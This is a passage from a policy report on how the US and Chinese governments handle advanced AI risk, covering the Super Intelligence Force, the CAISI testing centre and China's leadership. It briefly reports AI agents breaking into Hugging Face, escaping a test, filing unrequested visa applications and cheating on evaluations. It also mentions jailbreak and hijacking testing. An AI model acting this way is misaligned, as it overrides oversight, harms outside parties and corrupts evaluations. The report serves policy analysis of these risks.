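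The charter commits the Force to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. According to reports collected in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biosecurity. The Force is also to consider standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation.

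Most of these are dangers from people misusing AI or from systems failing where the public depends on them. The science advisers' report comes closer to loss of control. It has three parts, on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". Judging by its heading alone, the last part could cover how to keep a very capable system under human authority, or only who pays when a chatbot causes harm.

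Despite its name, the Force shows no sign of studying superintelligence in the strict sense. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence". Clayton presumably meant the word in the administration's sense.

The charter's most concrete proposal is to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Michael is designing a reporting system under which laboratories would give early warning of such events and "other issues". If "other issues" includes a model that deceives its testers, the system would give the government information that safety researchers badly want. Someone would still have to decide which odd behaviours companies must report, and safety researchers are the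 obvious people to consult.

### Whom the Force consults

Trump announced that the Force would approach consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, providers of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eleven days later, after the Force's first meeting, the White House issued a second list, which included developers of frontier models, other AI companies, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, "industry stakeholders" and law enforcement agencies.

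Neither list mentions universities, research institutes or safety researchers, although Trump's includes religious organisations. This is only weak evidence that the Force isn't consulting any researchers. "Public interest groups" could include an organisation such as the Future of Life Institute, companies can bring their own safety staff to meetings, and the science advisers can contact professors directly. The lists also describe plans, and officials often talk to people they hadn't planned to consult.

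In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Given that, it is unlikely to announce something as small as a phone call with a researcher.

The December statement shows how technical advice can reach the Force without the adviser being named. In it, officials and companies repeated "the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Judging that takes specialist knowledge, so some expert had presumably advised the government, but CNA's summary doesn't identify anyone.

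### From October to December

Stan reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the same week, its four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The unexpected applications were minor compared with the Hugging Face attack, but they raise a similar question about who was directing the model. The task force was dealing with the behaviour of AI agents from the start, even though its charter focuses on other threats.

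On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will pursue foreign states, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud. These are all human offenders, so it does little to address loss of control over AI.

A change at CAISI, the government's testing centre, could matter more. Three days later, AP reported in a story carried by Broadband Breakfast (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could bring people who test models closer to the president's staff, but critics fear it will also let the White House soften their findings.

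The December meeting on the accord was again with companies. CNA says only that their "representatives" came, so safety staff may have attended. The Force could easily have met independent researchers by then without the press noticing. The science advisers' report will probably be the clearest evidence, if it names the experts they consulted.

### Clayton's case for speed

Clayton's main argument is that "the risk of not being first is high". He told The Wall Street Journal that falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries, known and unknown. Trump argues that more regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China.

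The argument is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons. If a hostile government had much better AI than the United States, it might break into American networks faster than anyone could repair them. But being first doesn't help a company control its own model. OpenAI was among the leaders when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A country that cuts testing short to stay ahead may also reach a dangerous system sooner. Clayton's defenders could reply that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful, but that depends on the United States intending to use the time. Clayton has dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown, telling CNBC, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy."

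A former SEC chairman, he expects oversight to develop through discussion with the companies, and compares it with the risk models that financial firms worked out with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The companies understand their systems better than any official does, and a rule written without them could be out of date within months. Financial regulators, however, can demand records and punish firms that refuse. Financial firms' risk models also draw on decades of recorded losses, and still failed badly in 2008. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI, so a model of that risk would rest much more on expert judgement, and the choice of experts would matter more.

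The administration also wants to rely on existing law where it can. The Force will recommend how agencies could better use their existing powers, and Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. He also said the Force would explore what new legislation Congress might pass. Existing law works reasonably well against fraud or hacking, where a court can punish the offender afterwards, but it offers much less protection against an irreversible accident.

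Democrats in Congress have focused on the Force's limited power to compel anyone to act. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, a representative from New Jersey, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Their criticism would apply even if Trump filled the Force with safety researchers, since he could ignore the researchers' advice or disband the group.

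AP's report on the testing centre compares AI with cars, which federal officials crash-test, publishing the results and setting safety standards for the whole industry. The accord leaves most of the checking of AI to the companies and the auditors they hire. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be put in place to carry out policy. The Force could then at least consult people who do not work for the companies it is meant to watch.

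### Company leaders and employees as messengers

Company leaders can get warnings about AI to the White House more easily than most academics can. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 because he thought new models needed more time for proper evaluation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. By the end of the month Clayton had rejected the proposal on national television, which shows that one of the president's senior advisers had heard the argument.

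Employees also spoke out in a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei made his proposal. A joint letter means that no signatory has to speak out alone, but it is short and general, and confidentiality agreements may keep out the most persuasive examples. It is unclear whether the letter influenced anyone in the White House; Clayton's reported remarks respond to Amodei's proposed slowdown.

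Safety concerns lose some credibility when an AI company raises them. If Anthropic asks for a slower pace, an official may wonder whether it wants to protect its position from smaller rivals. The Force's charter already treats regulatory capture as a danger, so its members have reason to be suspicious. The same argument could be harder to dismiss on those grounds if it came from a university researcher with no shares in the industry.

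A chief executive also gives officials only one company's position, after lawyers and colleagues have shaped it, and usually leaves out disagreements among the company's researchers. Some of the most useful information is embarrassing, such as how long a company took to notice that its agents had escaped a test, which Hawley wanted to know about OpenAI. Executives have reason to play down such delays, so the Force will hear about them reliably only if its reporting system requires companies to disclose them or if it asks someone independent to check.

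## The US government's testing centre and the researchers it works with

The federal government already employs people who could check what AI companies tell the Super Intelligence Force. They work at CAISI, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. CAISI tests frontier models, often before their public release. The Biden administration created it partly to bring safety researchers into government. In 2026 it lost two directors within about three months and stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, while the White House took closer control of its work.

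### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models. Christiano had spent years on the problem of losing control of AI. He had helped develop one of the main methods for training chatbots at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that METR grew out of.

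The institute also formed a consortium of outside organisations, which had more than 280 members by December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, a reference site. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, as MeriTalk reports. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that the centre would now be the AI industry's main contact in government and help companies write voluntary standards. Lutnick kept the testing, and his department renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI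 and later signed up three more companies.

After Trump's order on "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's CAISSI page largely repeats the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Two directors gone and $10 million a year

Collin Burns, a safety researcher who had done alignment research at OpenAI, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. The White House had him removed when it realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

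Officials have good reason to worry that a director might favour a former employer. But only a few companies train frontier models, and many of the people who know how to test one have worked for them. If the White House rules out candidates because of which company they worked for, it will have few qualified people left to choose from.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has also run the centre since then. The centre still had no permanent head in early November.

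ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year and calls it "tiny". The article reports that staff have left but doesn't give the number who remain. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for more funding for the body that tests them, but OpenAI may prefer a single federal tester to different rules in every state.

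NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI specialists to apply for federal jobs, join the centre as guest researchers or collaborate with it through non-profits. NIST has also announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. These arrangements let independent researchers work with the government for months at a time, which a congressional hearing does not. NIST does not say how many have taken up the offer or whether any of them study loss of control.

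The best-documented outside partner is the company Scale AI, which has worked with the centre since February 2025. Their first joint benchmark, or standard test, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

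### How a pre-release test works

The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement does not mention Meta, which also trains large models.

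The company then gives the centre access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Released models refuse many requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Testing with those safeguards in place would show how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them.

Next, the testers measure what the model can do. They are instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They might have the model answer expert questions or look for flaws in software, and then compare its scores with those of earlier models. The agreements allow some of this work to take place in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about real threats. Specialists from other agencies can take part and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce.

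The results can then go back to the company, which may fix what the testers found. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". It also says that the agreements help the government understand what AI can do, but it does not say which officials receive the reports or how quickly. The public usually sees none of this, and NDTV noted in July that the agency had revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

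The centre's published mission doesn't give it the power to delay a release. If its testers found something alarming before a launch, they could warn the company and their own superiors, but the company could still go ahead. Other parts of the government have more power. In June 2026 the administration blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, until Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. The centre is part of Lutnick's department and may well have advised him, but NDTV's report on the ban doesn't mention it having a role.

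Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House's unpublished testing framework from August covers the hacking abilities of advanced models. The centre has a role in it, but outsiders cannot tell how large. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, adds that the White House did not disclose which measures testers would use or when companies would start.

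### What the published evaluations measure

The centre's recent published assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testers don't need an agreement with the developer to examine such a model, and they have no confidential access to protect. This probably helps explain why these reports are public and most others are not.

In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It combined the model's benchmark results into one score, compared this with the scores of leading American models over time, and concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). The centre also compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent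 higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The second report, CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released on 16 June. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was closer to the American frontier, performing similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

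The centre compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would be expected to solve ten out of eleven such tasks. The scale can be used to compare models released months apart, but the ranking depends on which tasks the testers choose. It also gives little information about how a model behaves when nobody has set it a task.

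The centre also tested GLM-5.2's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and hijacking, in which someone takes over an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist both better than other Chinese open-weight models did. NIST (2026) warns that this offers limited protection, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards.

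Both reports help show how far ahead of China the United States is, a question that matters a great deal in Washington. Clayton's case for speed depends on the answer. Neither set of results shows whether American companies can control their own models, which include the most capable ones.

### Loss of control and AI research by AI

The centre's mission statement mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models, and hidden "backdoors" that a foreign developer might build into a system, but not loss of control or AI systems that do AI research. The list of risks begins with "such as", so testers are free to look at others, but the text would give a director little support for spending scarce money on recursive self-improvement.

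In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including on software and AI development. Such tests can show how much of an AI researcher's work a model could take over. The centre may have since run similar tests on unreleased models without telling the public.

The centre's clearest work on loss of control came in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. It joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover agents that, without instruction, undermine the rules or safeguards meant to limit a task or preserve human oversight. What happened at Hugging Face fits this description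 well.

The ten recommended practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding to it, recovering from it and reporting it. Companies should watch for unexpected activity and shut down unwanted behaviour. They should confirm that they have contained the problem before letting the agents resume work, and they should notify the government. The advice on detection is probably the part that companies most need, because OpenAI found its agents' break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Companies face no penalty for ignoring any of the practices.

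The centre had started work on AI incidents before July. NIST held a workshop on managing them in May, and the administration's AI Action Plan had called for work on incident response a year earlier. The Hugging Face attack may have made the guidance more urgent, but it did not prompt it. Outside specialists in a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents commented on the guidance, though ExecutiveGov does not name them.

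The centre's research blog also has a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". If an agent finds the answers instead of solving the problem, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July, the test result is worthless. So some staff at the centre work on problems close to those of safety researchers, even though the mission statement doesn't mention these problems.

### The larger British institute

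Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's $10 million, although Britain has no major AI developer of its own. The money lets it do research outside the American centre's stated mission. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. It also pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The American centre could hardly match this on its budget and still keep up with each new model.

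Funding does not guarantee the British institute access to American models, which it tests through voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the institute said in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government on it, according to the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

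If the reports are accurate, the White House wanted to review the most capable models before foreign testers did. The American centre's skills would then matter more, because no other public body could check its findings for some weeks.

### How findings reach the White House

The centre formally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to Lutnick. But White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross have helped run it since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited them to manage it jointly. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

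It is unclear who the three officials are or whether they ever moved. The informal reporting line that became public in November fits this plan, but the account came from two anonymous former officials, and such arrangements leave few documents.

Cairncross also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force's working group on the companies' accord, so he could take a worrying test result straight to the people overseeing it. This is the shortest route from a government tester to the president's advisers, but nobody has shown publicly that a finding has reached them this way. The government has not published a briefing by the centre to the Force or said which of its decisions relied on the centre's tests. The administration has also left the centre out of important work. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, and included the Commerce Department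 but not CAISI.

Some people think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings, which is harder to check now that it has stopped publishing its assessments. Congress was asking in August why it had stopped, and in late November the NIST page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment from July under its news. The guidance the centre published in October contains advice to companies but no test results.

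In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The centre could name the kinds of risk it tested for and say whether the company fixed the problems before release, while keeping secret any details that would help attackers.

Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, which would prevent a future president from abolishing or renaming it by order alone. To protect the staff from pressure, Congress would also have to decide who appoints the director, which results the centre must publish, and whether its testers may warn Congress directly when a company or the White House ignores them.

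## What China's top leaders hear from their scientists

Between October 2022 and April 2026, China's Politburo held one study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture on 25 April 2025. The Party has not published what he said, only a summary of Xi Jinping's remarks afterwards. To judge whether China's leaders have heard about the risk of losing control of AI, outsiders must therefore rely on how these sessions work, who else has access to officials, and a few phrases in official texts.

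### How a study session works

A study session lasts about two hours, and an expert's lecture usually takes up most of it. The subject is a priority for the general secretary, now Xi. Party officials choose the lecturer and then work with him on the text, according to an anonymous writer in the newsletter ChinaTalk. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he spent more than three months preparing. A lecturer may rehearse up to three times.

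By then the lecture is unlikely to surprise Xi. ChinaTalk describes the sessions as a way to settle and broadcast the leader's views, and seldom as a way to develop new policy. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who similarly listed signaling to lower officials and building consensus among the leaders as two of the sessions' uses. A lecturer may still have some influence during the preparation, when he spends weeks with aides who also draft other texts. What Xi says at a session can also appear in later policy. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

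人民网's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list on the People's Daily website, gives details of 24 Politburo study sessions up to April 2026. At four of them, Politburo members gave the talks themselves, although a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) says the Politburo always invites an outside expert. Fewer than half of the 20 lecturers at the other sessions came from universities. The rest worked mainly for Party departments, the armed forces and state research institutes, so a professor like Zheng is less typical than he may appear.

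After a session, Xinhua, the state news agency, normally reports that the lecturer made suggestions and that the members discussed them, but not what the suggestions were. A fuller text of Xi's speech sometimes follows months later. For instance, the Party journal Qiushi printed his speech from a January 2026 session, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), in its eleventh issue of the year.

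### The session of April 2025

If the preparations took three months, officials chose the subject around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was drawing worldwide attention with its new models. The title was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Most of the six paragraphs in Xinhua's summary of Xi's speech, as translated by CSET, are about chips, software, data, industry and talent.

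The fifth paragraph is about risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He called for China to speed up its work on laws, regulations and ethical rules, and to set up systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". He also said AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

The only earlier session on AI was on 31 October 2018, with Gao Wen of Peking University as lecturer. Xi asked officials there to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks" and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" (DigiChina's translation). He used the same three Chinese adjectives in 2025, though English translations may differ because one Chinese word means both "safe" and "secure". But in 2018 he described the risks only as "potential", near the end of a long paragraph on schools, health care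 and public services. By 2025 the risks had their own paragraph and a list of systems to build.

Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, pointed out that a 2021 ethics code and a February 2025 national emergency plan had already mentioned similar systems. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the most extreme risks.

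Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck that the summary does not mention large language models, agents, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. She also took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in these subjects, since his field is computer vision and pattern recognition.

The writer in ChinaTalk was more hopeful, noting that both men who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and wants philosophers and lawyers to help deal with its dangers. Gao co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, but it appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it is weak evidence of why the Party chose him. Zheng's warnings are general, and he has also named self-awareness in machines as a goal for the field, which many safety researchers would find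 alarming. Neither man is mainly a safety researcher. Zheng may have told the Politburo a good deal about loss of control, or he may have given it only a sentence or two.

### Scientists and scholars with access

Other Chinese experts have been much more explicit about loss of control. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, all professors at Tsinghua University, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. The article, published in Science in 2024, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

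Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, trained many of China's leading computer scientists. He is also one of the main Chinese figures in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings with Western scientists. Xi praised him highly in a 2024 letter, which ChinaTalk cites as one sign that Xi listens to safety-minded scientists. But the letter marked Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China, so it is better evidence of his standing than of Xi's interest in his warnings. That standing is probably enough for him to get a policy report read.

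Xue, the policy scholar who joined Sanders's panel in April 2026, has better-documented access. He has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. In 2021 the national expert committee he chairs issued the ethics code that Wagner and Zhou mention. The code requires that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeated the second point, and Xi used the same Chinese words in a July 2026 speech.

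This phrase about control can be traced from a committee of experts to Xi more clearly than any other, but that doesn't prove that Xue persuaded him. The science ministry set up the committee, so officials may have influenced the code's wording, and by 2026 the phrase had been standard government language for years.

A second possible borrowing is less convincing. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and in April 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good". Singer believed the term came directly from the international safety discussions. But Xi was describing the benefits of AI for poorer countries, while Xue meant that everyone gains when someone prevents a disaster. ChinaTalk also points out that Xi said "international" rather than "global", which leaves more room for deals with selected countries.

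Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has been the most outspoken of the group. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He has also served on Xue's committee, which gives him a regular way to reach the science ministry.

Zhang was president of the technology company Baidu and now leads an institute for AI industry research. Like Zeng, he signed the 2023 statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His years in industry may make officials more willing to listen to him, but no public document connects his views to a decision.

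Fu Ying, who is now at Tsinghua, is a former vice foreign minister rather than a technical expert. She has argued for cooperating with the United States on AI safety and has taken part in unofficial talks about it. Unlike most computer scientists, she knows how ministries work and whom to approach. Any advice she gives ministries is private.

China's leaders also hear from executives, as Trump does. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, discussed the development and governance of AI with members of the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. Tim Cook of Apple chairs the board, and the other members are business leaders, deans and scholars. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding spoke of "safeguarding common security" and that the visitors expressed their commitment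 to the Chinese market. The article mentions no discussion of loss of control.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" in a public speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Other published texts had led up to it, though unevenly. One is Xinhua's summary of the January 2026 Politburo study session, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

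| Date | Occasion | Wording on risk or control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Study session on AI | AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee | "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" |
| April 2025 | Study session on AI | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| January 2026 | Study session on future industries | "guard against related risks" |
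| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |

The plenum decision is the most authoritative text in the table, because the Central Committee adopted it and ministries must carry it out, but it is also one of the vaguest. ChinaTalk complained in the spring of 2025 that the promised oversight system had produced nothing of substance.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang addressed the same Shanghai conference. Geopolitechs (2025) summarises his three suggestions as wider access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance, and reports that he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That October the Central Committee published its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. They promoted the use of AI throughout the economy and called for better laws, policies and ethical rules, in nearly the same words Xi used in April. They contained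 no separate warning about loss of control.

Economic policy meetings have been just as brief. In April 2026 the Politburo called for better AI governance and full implementation of "AI Plus", the campaign to use AI in every industry, according to 星島頭條's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026). On 30 July, less than two weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, it made a similar pairing, according to 哈尔滨广播电视台's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026).

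That speech went further than anything before it. Xi asked how people should get along with machines that think, and said AI should be a trusted tool. He distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, by which he probably meant dangers that come from the system itself and dangers that come from its use. Near the end, he called for safeguards against loss of control to keep pace with the technology.

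In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She said he had already raised loss of control at the January session, but about future technologies in general. Xinhua's summary of that session has only the mild phrase in the table. If Arcesati is right, the summary left the warning out, and the 2018 and 2025 summaries may have left out similar warnings.

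The Hugging Face incident is unlikely to explain the new wording, because Xi spoke on 17 July, four days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. Global Times (2026) reports that he returned to the theme on 19 November, telling Trump that AI must always remain under human control.

### Two ways to read the wording

One reading is that the leaders have come to take loss of control seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains in DigiChina why this might have happened by 2026. While Chinese models lagged, officials thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem and regulated how people used them instead. Now that the models are close to the frontier, the danger is nearer. The summary of the 2025 session also fits this reading, since Xi was speaking to colleagues and Xinhua published his words mainly for officials at home.

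The other reading is that the wording serves diplomacy and domestic control. "Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. In the 2025 summary, Xi applied the word to chips and software to mean that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. Censors would call a chatbot controllable if it avoids forbidden subjects.

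"Loss of control" is harder to explain in this way, but it is also imprecise. The day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay on human control of AI. Arcesati thinks the essay points to a broad definition of control that includes keeping human judgement and power. People could lose both by relying too much on AI, even if it obeys them. She sees no clear sign that the leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

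The setting in Shanghai also supports the diplomatic reading. Xi was celebrating the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization and offering developing countries 5,000 training places. Right after saying that AI must stay under human control, he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, presumably a reference to American restrictions on chips. Lu sees another motive, because Beijing gains influence if it appears to share the concerns of the foreign scientists and former heads of state who have called for limits on AI.

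The rules China sets for AI developers are a better guide to its leaders' concerns than their speeches. If the leaders feared loss of control over AI above all, companies would have to test for it before releasing a model, and someone would have the power to block the release. China's binding interim measures of 2023 instead require companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Wagner and Zhou wrote in DigiChina in 2025 that the regulations dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. We would expect this if the leaders' main concern were domestic control.

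Some of Xi's language has since become law. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state will strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but the clause places no specific duty on developers. In July 2026 Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as "modest". Singer's forecast of imminent regulation therefore looks premature, and Wagner and Zhou, who had doubted that Xi's speech would speed things up, were closer to the truth.

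Beijing's support for open-weight models also counts against the first reading. A company cannot recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so a government very worried about loss of control would hesitate to encourage open releases of the most capable models. Xi endorsed open source again in Shanghai. Arcesati mentions press reports that China may restrict foreign access to some open models, but she could not tell whether officials fear the models themselves or want to keep Chinese know-how at home.

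China's leaders most likely regard loss of control as a real danger but give it a lower priority than economic growth, independence from foreign technology and political stability. Their weak requirements don't prove that the concern is insincere. The United States has no federal law that makes companies test for loss of control either, even though several American politicians plainly worry about it. Both governments want their companies to stay competitive.

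Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in DigiChina that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and tighter limits on what companies may release. If those tests cover deception, or a model's ability to copy itself or resist a shutdown, the scientists' warnings will have reached the people who write the rules. More test questions about forbidden political topics would suggest that "control" still has its older meaning.

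## China's safety association, laboratories and standards bodies

In China, standards committees, state laboratories and universities do much of the work of turning phrases like "loss of control" into technical rules. Contacts between researchers and officials are easier to document in these bodies than at the Politburo, because researchers and officials often sign the same texts. Since 2024 these texts have become much more explicit about AI escaping human control, but most are still only advisory.

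### CnAISDA, a network without its own staff

In February 2025, several Chinese research institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, written by an attendee, describes CnAISDA as China's response to the American and British safety institutes. The official Chinese delegation, led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile at the summit.

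*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of the two institutes, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI and mostly serves industry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest suspect that it handles administration, or that it was included to represent economic development among so many people worried about safety.

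As of June 2025, China's safety association had no known separate staff, research teams or budget. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time employees.

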